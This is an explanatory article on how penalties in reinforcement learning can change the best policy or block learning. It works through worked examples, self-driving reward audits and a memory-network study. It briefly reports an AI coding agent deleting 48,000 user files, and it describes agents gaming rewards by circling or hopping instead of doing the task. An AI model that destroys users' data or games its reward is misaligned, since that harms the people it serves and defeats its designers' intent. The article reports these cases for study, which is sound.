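# Penalising bad moves in reinforcement learning without misleading the agent

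## What is a penalty for, and what can go wrong with it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. The program receives a number after each action, and a negative number is a penalty. Designers like penalties because they are an easy way to discourage mistakes, such as losing a knight in chess, driving a robot into a wall or running an unnecessary search. This often works, but some moves that look like mistakes lead to enough reward later to make up for the initial loss, and a penalty can teach the program to avoid those too.

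### How an agent learns from reward

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything outside its control. At each step the agent observes the state, which describes its situation (the position on a chessboard, for example), and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and this rule may involve chance. Many tasks are divided into episodes that end, such as single games or trips through a maze.

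Training aims to maximise the return, the total of all the rewards still to come. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, define it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts for 9. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones.

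To choose well, an agent needs to know both an action's immediate reward and what the action leads to. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. It is written Q* when that policy is the best one. The value of a state is the expected return from following the policy from that state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, defines the advantage of an action as its action value minus the value of the state. An action with a positive advantage has a higher expected return than following the policy from that state.

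A state can have a low reward but a high value. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto give the example of a state that always yields little reward itself but regularly leads to states that yield a lot. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the agent has to estimate values from experience, which is much harder. The agent also has to explore, trying actions that are new to it or have looked poor so far, to find out what they are worth. Exploring takes up steps that it could have spent on actions it already knows yield reward.

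### Poor means and unwanted outcomes

A designer might subtract a point whenever a chess program loses a piece, because players who lose pieces usually go on to lose the game. The goal is to win, and the number of pieces left at the end doesn't matter in itself. Such a penalty is therefore advice about how to reach the goal. The advice is probably sound on the whole, but it is wrong in a position where giving up the queen forces checkmate.

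A penalty for deleting a user's files specifies part of what the designer wants, rather than how the agent should write software. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent running on Claude Code, a coding tool, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Even if the deletion had helped the agent with its task, the files would still have been gone. Because the designer wants the files kept, a reward that left this out would describe the wrong task.

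OpenAI dealt with a related problem when it trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. If the reward is given once per task, this is equivalent to penalising the model for reverting the edits, because only the difference between the outcomes affects which policy is best. OpenAI also warns that a harmless-sounding request such as "clean the folder" can end in a command like rm -rf, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The harm is the loss of data the user meant to keep, and a user may want the whole folder deleted. A penalty on the command itself would therefore be advice again, since it would rest on a guess, based on the action alone, about whether harm will follow.

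A rough test is whether the designer would still object to the action if it served the rest of the goal perfectly well. The designer would still object to losing the files, but not to losing the queen. A software assistant's wasteful tool call is a mixed case. The call uses money and time, which the designer may well care about, so a penalty equal to what it uses is part of the goal. Any penalty beyond that reflects the designer's opinion that the call will not help.

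Designers have a practical reason to distinguish penalties for outcomes they care about from terms that merely encourage a style of behaviour. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* with the example of a car that should save fuel and avoid collisions. A fuel penalty could discourage the car from accelerating out of danger. If the designer has weighted both penalties correctly, though, the collision penalty far outweighs the fuel penalty, and any trade-off the car makes between them improves the overall result. A term that merely encourages a style of driving lacks this safeguard, because training can increase it at the expense of everything the designer cares about.

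### "What", not "how"

Sutton and Barto make this distinction a rule in their third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where they write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Their example is chess, where the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. A program that also earned reward for taking pieces or controlling the centre might find a way to take pieces even if it lost the game. Penalising lost pieces is the same mistake, because the program might hold on to its pieces even if that lost it the game. In a footnote, they say that knowledge about how to play is better put in the initial policy (the behaviour the agent starts with) or the initial value function (the estimates it starts with).

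Designers often break this rule. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that at least 13 of them rewarded or penalised ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Such terms can do harm. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from giving more room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the eight of these publications that they studied closely, none of the teams had separated such terms from the reward for the task itself. One team reported that its cars missed the best line partly because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track, which the reward explicitly encouraged. Many designers may never notice such problems, because an extra term can speed up learning while lowering the best performance that the agent can reach, and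 the faster learning shows up first.

Still, the temptation has a real cause, since a reward that follows the rule sometimes fails to teach the agent. Sutton and Barto describe a project in which Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height from rising air. The team first followed the rule, rewarding the altitude gained by the end of the episode and giving a large penalty for touching the ground. The glider did not learn in episodes of realistic length. After trying several alternatives, the team got the best learning from a reward at every step that combined the vertical speed and acceleration of the wind. Sutton and Barto also report experiments in which an agent with limited time, information or computing power came closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a somewhat different one. Researchers found these exceptions to the rule by search, however, so they lend little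 support to a penalty that a designer adds because a move looks bad.

### Does a penalty for bumping into things break the rule?

Just before they state the rule, Sutton and Barto suggest penalties for a robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot might get +1 for each can, and negative rewards "when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it". On their face, these negative rewards are for how the robot collects cans.

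Whether avoiding bumps is part of the robot's goal depends on why the designer minds them. If bumps dent the furniture or hurt people, avoiding them is part of the goal and the penalty belongs in the reward. If the designer only worries that a robot that keeps hitting walls will collect fewer cans, the penalty is advice, and in principle unnecessary, because the lost time already lowers the return. Sutton and Barto do not say which they have in mind. A penalty for being yelled at is even harder to classify, since a person may yell because the robot has just run over their foot or because they think it is looking for cans in the wrong room.

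A clearer example is the chapter's maze, where the agent receives −1 for every step before it escapes. This penalty expresses the goal of escaping quickly, not a preference about the route. In one of the chapter's exercises, a designer instead gives a robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and the robot shows no improvement. Every escape earns a return of 1 however long it takes, so the reward doesn't favour faster escapes. A penalty for each step adds the designer's missing preference for speed.

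The penalties are consistent with the rule as long as each one measures something the designer would mind for its own sake. Their size matters too, because an agent will accept a penalty if doing so earns it enough extra reward. In another version of the can-collecting robot, running the battery flat gives a reward of −3, and each can gives a reward of 1. Leaving discounting aside, the agent would run the battery flat if that let it gather four extra cans. This is reasonable for a battery, but if the designer wants to rule out an act whatever it achieves, a penalty that can be outweighed may be the wrong tool, even though the objection is to the act itself.

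### The sacrifice example

A decision problem with two states is enough to quantify the difficulty. The agent starts in state A, where it can "cash in", which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode, or "sacrifice", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B. In B it can "finish" for a reward of 10 or "blunder" for a reward of 0, and either action ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

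The best policy is to sacrifice and then finish. The reward of 10 comes one step later, so Q*(A, sacrifice) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while Q*(A, cash in) = 4.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Q* | Advantage under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cash in | 4 | episode ends | 4 | −5 |
| A | sacrifice | 0 | state B | 9 | 0 |
| B | finish | 10 | episode ends | 10 | 0 |
| B | blunder | 0 | episode ends | 0 | −10 |

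The sacrifice and the blunder earn the same reward. A designer who subtracts points whenever a move gains nothing immediately will penalise both, although the sacrifice is the best move available and the blunder loses 10. The two moves differ only in the last two columns, whose values nobody knows before the agent has learned the task.

An action's value also depends on how well the agent plays afterwards. A beginner that picks actions at random in B gets 5 there on average, so a sacrifice is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to it, barely more than the 4 it gets for cashing in.

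### Two ways to lose the sacrifice

Now suppose the designer thinks sacrifices are mistakes and attaches a penalty of 6 to them. Sacrificing and then finishing returns −6 + 9 = 3, while cashing in still returns 4, so cashing in has become the best policy. An agent that learns perfectly will learn to cash in, because the rewards now define a different task from the one the designer intended.

A penalty of 2 causes a different problem. Sacrificing and then finishing returns 7, so it is still the best policy by a wide margin. But the beginner that picks at random in B averages only −2 + 4.5 = 2.5 from a sacrifice, which is less than the 4 for cashing in. Without the penalty, it would average 4.5 and do better by sacrificing. If it stops sacrificing because of the lower return, it also stops visiting B, so it never learns that it should always finish.

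Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a heavy penalty for collisions may similarly lead a car to settle for not moving at all, because it correctly finds that its current driving is not safe enough. They answer that a good enough starting policy, or extra rewards that the designer keeps separate from the task's own, can get the car past that point.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, found both problems with extra rewards in small grid worlds where the agent sees only the few squares around it. With a plain bonus for getting closer to the goal, the agent failed to learn the task in all 20 runs. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares can earn a return of about 2 under such a bonus, at least as much as reaching the goal, so the best policy itself can change. They also tried potential-based shaping, which adds rewards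 without changing the best policy. Shaping based on the length of the open path to the goal sped up learning in grids with lava. But in a simpler grid with only a wall, and with the narrower of two fields of view, the agent still moved in loops in some runs and never learned the task.

One way to tell the two failures apart is to start the agent with the right behaviour and continue training. Under the penalty of 2, an agent that already sacrifices and finishes will keep doing so, because no other policy has as high a return. Under the penalty of 6, it will learn to cash in instead, because cashing in has a higher return. More exploration or a better starting point can therefore fix the first failure, but in the second they only help the agent learn to cash in sooner.

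## When does a penalty change which behaviour is best?

In the sacrifice example, a penalty of 6 on sacrificing changed the best policy and a penalty of 2 did not. With a penalty of c, sacrificing and then finishing returns 9 − c, while cashing in still returns 4. Cashing in is therefore best when c is greater than 5, the difference between the two unpenalised action values.

The same reasoning works for any penalty that the agent can incur only once. If the penalty falls on the best action and the agent could avoid it by taking the next-best action, the best policy changes when the penalty exceeds the difference between the two actions' values.

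A penalty can mislead the agent only if it falls on a good action, so a penalty on an action that the best policy never takes can be as large as the designer likes. For example, subtracting 1,000 for a blunder in state B would leave the return from sacrificing and finishing at 9 and would not raise the return of any other policy.

The designer seldom knows the gap in advance, and the gap has little to do with how bad a move looks. If the reward of 10 came eight steps after the sacrifice instead of one, the sacrifice would look the same but be worth 10 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 4.3. A penalty of 0.4 would then be enough to make cashing in the best choice.

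In chess, a penalty for losing material can easily make a draw score higher than a win. Suppose a win earns 1 and a draw 0, without discounting, and the designer subtracts 0.1 for each point of material lost, counting a queen as 9 points and a rook as 5. A program that gives up its queen to force checkmate gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is still better than a draw in which it loses nothing. If the checkmate also costs a rook, the program gets 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so the draw is better.

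The size of a penalty limits how much task reward the agent can lose, even if the designer doesn't know the gap. An agent that maximises its return gives up reward from the task only if it avoids at least as much in penalties. A one-off penalty of 0.1 can therefore lower its return from the task by at most 0.1. The penalty of 6 in the example lowers it by 5. The limit applies only to agents that find the best policy under the new rewards, and an agent that fails to find it can lose far more.

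### Penalties that add up

Many penalties recur. A robot that has to work close to a wall, for example, might pay a small penalty for its position at every step. If it pays c at every step forever, the total is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

Russell and Norvig use the same sum in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, to show that discounted returns stay finite. A penalty of c at every step adds up to 10c when γ = 0.9 and 100c when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.06 per step therefore adds up to 6, which can outweigh a gap of 5.

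A single formula covers both one-off and recurring penalties. Let V be a policy's expected return without the penalty, and N the expected number of times it incurs the penalty, with later occasions discounted like rewards. With the penalty, the policy returns V − cN. The best policy then loses to a rival when

c > (V of the best policy − V of the rival) / (N of the best policy − N of the rival),

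provided that the best policy incurs the penalty more often. If it doesn't, no penalty of this kind can put the rival ahead. For the penalty on sacrificing, the formula gives (9 − 4)/(1 − 0) = 5, as before. When there are several rivals, the one with the lowest threshold overtakes the best policy first.

### A cost for every step

Designers often give the agent a small penalty for every step to make it finish faster. This penalty favours policies that end the episode early, even though it is the same for every action.

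In the sacrifice example, cashing in takes one step, while sacrificing and finishing takes two. With a step penalty of k, the longer policy loses k on the first step and 0.9k, after discounting, on the second, so it returns 9 − 1.9k. Cashing in returns 4 − k, so it becomes the better choice when k exceeds 5/0.9, or about 5.56. Above that value, both returns are negative, and the agent cashes in because that ends the penalties sooner.

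The threshold of 5.56 falls quickly as the payoff is delayed. If the reward of 10 comes eight steps after the sacrifice, the patient policy gains only 0.3 over cashing in and incurs the step penalty eight more times. A penalty of 0.06 per step is then enough to make cashing in the better choice. A step penalty is neutral only when every policy takes the same number of steps, as in a game of fixed length or a task that never ends.

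Russell and Norvig's chapter shows what step penalties of different sizes do in a small grid, four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. An exit worth +1 is in the top right corner, and an exit worth −1 is just below it. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is. There is no discounting.

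| Penalty per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| More than about 1.6 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| About 0.085 to 0.43 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| 0.04 | Take the longer and safer route, with a small risk in a few squares |
| Less than about 0.022 | Take no risk, even if that means bumping into a wall many times |
| Below zero (a reward for each step) | Avoid both exits forever |

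Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. *Exercise 17.7* asks students to find all the thresholds and hints that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the step reward, so each threshold is a point where the lines for two policies cross, as in the formula above.

From the starting square, the bad exit is four moves away and the good one is five. In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) draws the best move in each square and shows that under the harshest penalties the agent goes straight along the edge to the bad exit. If moves never slipped, the agent would prefer the bad exit only when the penalty per move was more than 2, because that exit saves one move and is worth 2 less. Slips make the trip to the good exit longer and less certain, so a smaller penalty is enough.

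Even much milder penalties affect how much risk the agent takes. Raising the step penalty from 0.04 to 0.1, for example, changes the best move in the square two to the right of the start from the long way round to a shortcut past the bad exit. The shortcut is right if the designer values time that highly, but if the designer only wanted the agent to dawdle less, the agent is now taking a risk the designer didn't intend.

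### Traps and discounting

The bad exit in the grid stops the penalties, but a robot that falls down a staircase or gets stuck on a steep slope may stay there for good. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied such traps in tasks where reaching the goal matters most and speed comes second. They found that if the designer penalises every action and does not discount, the plan with the highest expected return also reaches the goal whenever that is possible. A trapped robot would collect penalties forever, so no saving of time can justify the risk. This guarantee does not apply to the grid, where an agent can also stop the penalties by leaving through the bad exit.

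With discounting, the guarantee fails because the total penalty for being trapped forever is finite. Suppose that γ = 0.9, each action carries a penalty of 1, and a safe route to the goal takes ten steps. The safe route's total discounted penalty is about 6.5. A shortcut reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise leaves the robot in a trap. Being trapped from the next step onwards adds a discounted penalty of 9, so the shortcut's expected penalty is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The best plan is therefore to take the shortcut, even though the robot then has a 50% chance of never reaching the goal.

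Rewarding the goal instead of penalising actions doesn't restore the guarantee if the designer still discounts future rewards. Koenig and Liu explain that discounting makes an agent give good outcomes more weight than their probability warrants. They also describe how to avoid this by deleting certain states before planning.

The problem matters in practice because engineers often discount rewards during training even when they will judge the agent by its total reward. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting: without it, a policy that loops forever can have an infinite value, and discounted returns make learning more stable.

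### The bicycle that rode in circles

A missing penalty can also change the best policy. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because on each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

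Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal just beyond the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward from one position to the next. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip between two positions gives a net reward of 1.

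Going straight from the first position to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Without discounting, an agent that shuttles back and forth long enough can exceed any such total, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Any bonus above 2 has this effect, because it exceeds the combined penalty for the two moves of a round trip.

A low discount factor can hide the mistake. With γ = 0.9, an agent next to the goal would earn only about 4.2 by moving back and forth forever, compared with 100 for finishing. Looping becomes the better choice only when γ is above about 0.995. A designer who tests the bonus with a low γ and then raises γ to give later rewards more weight could therefore make looping the best behaviour without changing the reward.

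The designer can fix this by adding a penalty of 3 for each move back. A round trip then lowers the total reward by 2, so the agent does best by going to the goal. Potential-based shaping instead makes the bonus and the penalty cancel over any loop.

### Do published penalties for crashing rank outcomes sensibly?

A designer who doesn't know the action gaps can still check whether a reward ranks a few complete outcomes correctly. Knox and colleagues did this for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crashed car a higher return than the parked one. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

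In one of these reward functions, the car earned a point for each metre per second of speed, ten times a second, and lost 10 points for a crash. Knox and colleagues estimated that driving halfway and crashing returned about 600, while staying parked returned −50. The crash penalty would have had to exceed about 660 for staying parked to score higher. The car typically earned 5 points per step and took more than a hundred steps before it crashed, so the penalty was twice the reward for a typical step but small compared with the total.

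Another reward function penalised the car for every second it was not at its desired speed. At a desired speed of 60 km/h, a parked car lost about 17 points a second, or 6,000 over the six-minute time limit. Rewards for keeping clear of other vehicles offset less than half of this. The penalty was 50 points for a crash, which ended the episode, and the same for running out of time. The car therefore lost fewer points by crashing early than by staying parked, just as a harsh step penalty made a quick bad ending better than a long wait for the agent in the grid.

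Two reward functions did rank the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues then calculated how much risk of crashing each would tolerate before staying parked became the better choice. In one of them, a crash halfway returned −10.1, staying parked −1 and a safe arrival 0.8. If p is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.83. Under this reward, driving is worthwhile even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. On the short routes in that task, this amounts to a crash every 110 metres or so.

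Even under the stricter of the two rewards, about one crash per kilometre was acceptable. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

These calculations assume particular speeds and route lengths, and they leave out the discounting that nearly all the teams used in training. Many of the differences are large enough, however, that moderate changes to the speeds or routes would not reverse them. All nine reward functions gave a safe arrival the highest return of the three outcomes, so a car that could always avoid crashing would still have reason to do so. But some risk is unavoidable on real roads, so the size of the penalty determines which risks are worth taking and when the car should stay parked.

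*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found similar faults in the rewards that come with standard robot benchmarks. Two researchers watched recordings of trained agents and judged whether they had done the task, and whether they had done it in the expected way. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the researchers judged all nine unnatural.

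To check that this was not just a quirk of training, the team wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These scored about as well on tasks that were meant to require walking or crawling. The study is small, with only two raters, but these programs' scores don't depend on anyone's judgement of what looks natural. In another benchmark, a robot that was meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

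Researchers have started to turn such comparisons into tools for designers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. In a study with 11 participants, they picked reward functions that led to good policies 41% more often when they had this measure.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use people's preferences to build the reward. The designer first identifies the task's ultimate purpose and the measurable outcomes that capture it, then chooses a subset of these outcomes as the terms of the reward. People's preferences between courses of behaviour determine the weight of each term. The size of a penalty for crashing would then come from the risks people are willing to accept, so the designer would not have to guess it.

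## Why can a penalty block learning when the best behaviour is unchanged?

In the sacrifice example, the threshold of 5 assumes that the agent always finishes once it reaches state B. But learning algorithms estimate an action's value from what the agent does afterwards at its current skill level. A beginner may not finish from B, so a much smaller penalty can teach it to avoid the sacrifice.

### How good does the agent have to be first?

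Suppose the agent finishes in B with probability q and blunders otherwise. With a penalty of c, a sacrifice is worth 9q − c to this agent, while cashing in is worth 4. Sacrificing is the better choice when

q > (4 + c)/9.

Without a penalty, sacrificing is better than cashing in if the agent then finishes more than 44% of the time. A beginner that picks at random in B finishes 50% of the time, so sacrificing is slightly better for it. A penalty of 2 raises the required finishing rate to 67%, and a penalty of 4 raises it to 89%. Any penalty between 0.5 and 5 makes cashing in the better choice for the beginner, although sacrificing and then finishing is still the best policy.

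The same thing can happen without a penalty. If B offered three actions and only one earned the 10, a beginner would finish a third of the time. A sacrifice would then be worth 3 to it, so it would first learn to cash in. A penalty on the familiar action has the opposite effect. Subtracting 2 from the reward for cashing in would send the beginner to B more often.

### Learning in the wrong direction

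Many agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in whichever direction raises the expected return fastest. If the agent sacrifices with probability p, its expected return is

J = 4(1 − p) + p(9q − c).

A simple agent stores one adjustable number for each state and converts it into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), so that a stored 0 means 50%. Each update changes the two numbers in proportion to the slope of J:

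slope for the number in A = p(1 − p)(9q − c − 4)

slope for the number in B = 9pq(1 − q)

For a beginner, p and q are both 0.5. Without a penalty, the slopes are 0.125 in A and 1.125 in B, so the agent learns both to sacrifice and to finish. With a penalty of 2, the slope in A becomes −0.375, while the slope in B stays the same. If each update moves each number by a tenth of its slope, the first update lowers the chance of sacrificing from 50% to 49.1% and raises the chance of finishing from 50% to 52.8%.

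The agent is now learning to avoid the sacrifice while getting better at exploiting it. It will recover if it reaches 67% in B while it still goes there often enough to learn. The slope in B is proportional to p, so if the agent sacrifices half as often, it improves half as fast there.

In this small problem, the agent recovers easily. If the updates are small and follow the average slope exactly, the chance of sacrificing falls only to 47% before climbing towards 100%. Even with a penalty of 4, it falls only to 27%.

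Recovery is much harder when the agent has more to learn after the sacrifice. Suppose the sacrifice leads at random to one of several positions like B, and the agent has to learn the right move in each separately. With ten such positions, it practises each a tenth as often, but it still learns about the sacrifice every time it sacrifices. The table shows how low the chance of sacrificing falls before it recovers.

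| Penalty | Skill needed | One position | Ten positions | A hundred positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 50% | 47% | 16% |
| 2 | 67% | 47% | 18% | 1 in 4 billion |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 1 in 4 million | practically zero |

In theory, the agent always recovers, because the chance of sacrificing never reaches zero. But an agent that sacrifices once in four billion episodes will not learn a hundred winning moves in any realistic amount of training. Without a penalty, the chance of sacrificing would rise from the first update, however many positions there were.

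Real agents usually do better than the results in this table, because what they learn in one position helps them in similar ones. A designer can also start some episodes in B, so that the agent keeps practising there even when it rarely sacrifices. But real updates come from a limited number of episodes, so a run of bad luck can push the agent further from the sacrifice than the average slope would.

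### The hot stove effect

Bad luck can make a cruder agent give up on the sacrifice. This agent tries the sacrifice, averages the returns, and keeps sacrificing only while that average is at least the 4 it can get by cashing in. It finishes in B half the time and never improves.

Without a penalty, a blunder on the first try gives an average of 0, so the agent gives up. If it finishes on the first try and blunders on the second, the average is 4.5, so it carries on. With a penalty of 2, the same two tries average 2.5, so it gives up. The penalty therefore raises the chance of giving up within two tries from 50% to 75%.

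Once the agent stops trying the sacrifice, it gets no more evidence about it, so an estimate that is too low stays too low. If the estimate is too high, the agent chooses the action again, and the disappointing results bring the estimate down. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

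Kim, Terlaak and Yu (2023), in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*, model a learner that repeats actions that have gone well and drops actions that have gone badly. When it chooses between a safe option and a risky one with the same average payoff, the risky option produces very poor results more often, and one such result can be enough to make the learner drop it. The learner therefore ends up avoiding risk even if it has no aversion to risk itself.

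Denrell and March found that learning of this kind is biased against both risky and novel options. The sacrifice is both risky and novel to a beginner, because its return varies from one try to the next and improves with practice. An agent that stops trying the sacrifice keeps its low estimate of the move's value and misses the practice that would have made the move worth more.

The bias remains even if the learner only samples an option less often instead of dropping it. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives an example with payoffs that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and one more otherwise. Its expected final average is −0.141, and the final average is below zero 58.7% of the time.

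The learner has calculated its averages correctly, but later samples dilute high early averages more than low ones. Suppose the true mean payoff is 0. If the first two samples average +1, ten more bring the expected average down to 1/6. If they average −1, a single extra sample raises it only to −2/3. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more, and it shrinks as the learner gathers more samples.

Better statistical methods remove only part of the problem. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, which account for sample size when they update their estimates. Their estimates are right on average, but if the payoffs follow a bell curve, more than half of these learners still end up with an estimate that is too low, and a minority with high estimates balances them out.

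Evidence from people is mixed. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, asked 42 students to choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2.

The students chose the better button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in earlier experiments whose results suggested the hot stove effect was weak. Four of them pressed it only once or twice. In another of Fujikawa's tests, the better button paid 32 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, and the students chose it 22% of the time. A person can give up on such a button after two zeros in a row. But people who base their choices on a few recent results would also avoid it, since most short runs contain no win.

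Denrell and March note that learners become more willing to try risky and new things when they learn more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. However, they also stay longer with options that really are poor. For a reinforcement learning agent, slower learning averages out bad luck but does not make up for inexperience. Slowing all of its learning equally would leave the figures in the table above unchanged, because the agent would also improve more slowly in B. Slowing only what the agent learns about the sacrifice itself would help.

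### A hidden path and a small penalty

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives an example of a penalty that stopped agents from learning. The agents had to follow an invisible path across a grid to a visible goal, and stepping off the path sent them back to the start. Each episode had a new path and lasted at most 128 steps. The path stayed the same throughout the episode, so an agent could find its way by trial and error if it remembered which squares were safe.

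In the basic version, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. In the penalised version, it also lost 1/128 for each step off the path. It would have taken 128 such steps to cancel the reward for reaching the goal.

The team tested six kinds of neural network, five with memory and one without. They trained each kind from ten different random starts, for 20 million steps per run, and measured success over the last fifth of the tests run during training. Average success rates ranged from 6% to 20% without the penalty and fell to 0% for every kind of network with it.

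They then added exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching something new. E3B gives a larger reward for observations that differ from those earlier in the episode. NovelD rewards the first visit in an episode to an observation that is more novel than the previous one.

| Network | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
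| GRU | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| LSTM | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| RetNet | 16% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 0% | 31% | 25% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Without a bonus, the penalised agents almost entirely stopped stepping off the path and used up all 128 steps of each episode. They chose quite randomly, but only among moves that kept them on squares they had already found to be safe.

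Malegaonkar and colleagues note that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall. An agent can do this only if it already knows the path, and one that has to discover a new path in each episode will sometimes fall. Even so, staying on safe squares was a poor choice, at least for the networks with the best memory. With the penalty and E3B, the GatedDeltaNet agents fell about 7 times per episode and reached the goal in 63% of the episodes for which the team also reports falls. The penalty for seven falls totals about 0.05. Even if every success came on the last possible step, these agents' discounted return would be about 0.28, compared with 0 for staying on safe squares.

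The GRU agents had less reward to lose by giving up. With E3B, they fell 14 times per episode and reached the goal 22% of the time. The falls lowered their return by about 0.11, so under the same pessimistic assumption it would be close to zero.

The difficulty is the same as with the sacrifice. Ignoring discounting, an agent that falls 14 times per episode has to reach the goal in 11% of episodes to break even. An untrained agent is unlikely to manage that, so it gets a higher return by staying on safe squares. It then stops trying new squares, so it cannot learn to find the path.

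Records of when agents first succeeded support this explanation. Malegaonkar and colleagues list three runs each for the GRU and GatedDeltaNet networks. Without a bonus, none of these agents reached the goal in any test during the 20 million steps. With either bonus, all of them did so within the first 10,000 steps. The agents without a bonus therefore had no successes to learn from.

It is less clear how the bonuses allowed the agents to learn. Averaged over all steps, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty for one fall, while NovelD's was only 0.3 times the penalty. Since both worked about equally well for GatedDeltaNet, Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus does not have to exceed the penalty. But NovelD concentrates its bonus on relatively few steps, so the average does not show whether the bonus exceeded the penalty on the steps that mattered.

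The bonuses also did not make up for a lack of memory, because exploring the path helps only if the agent can remember what it found. With the bonuses, the GRU and LSTM agents returned only to roughly their earlier low scores, and the agents without memory still almost never succeeded.

A small reward for safe behaviour lowered success almost as much as the penalty did. In another version of the task, the agent earned about 0.0008 each time it returned to a square it had already visited. Collecting this reward forever would have been worth at most 0.16, so going to the goal was still the best policy. But without a bonus, average success fell to between 1% and 7%. A reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path raised the RetNet agents' success rate to 75%.

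### Why did the penalty do no such harm in a second task?

The team also tried a penalty in a task where the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. The penalty was 1/845 per move, again scaled to the maximum length of an episode. Without a bonus, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents scored about 50% with or without the penalty, no better than guessing. The penalty lowered GatedDeltaNet's score from 76% to 68% and Mamba-2's from 86% to 79%, but no kind of network collapsed. The agents without memory improved from 35% to 50%.

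Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to this task having no equivalent state where the agent can stay without penalty. This is hard to reconcile with their own description of the task, which includes an action that carries no penalty and that they call a "zero-cost sanctuary". An agent could presumably have avoided the penalty by repeating that action.

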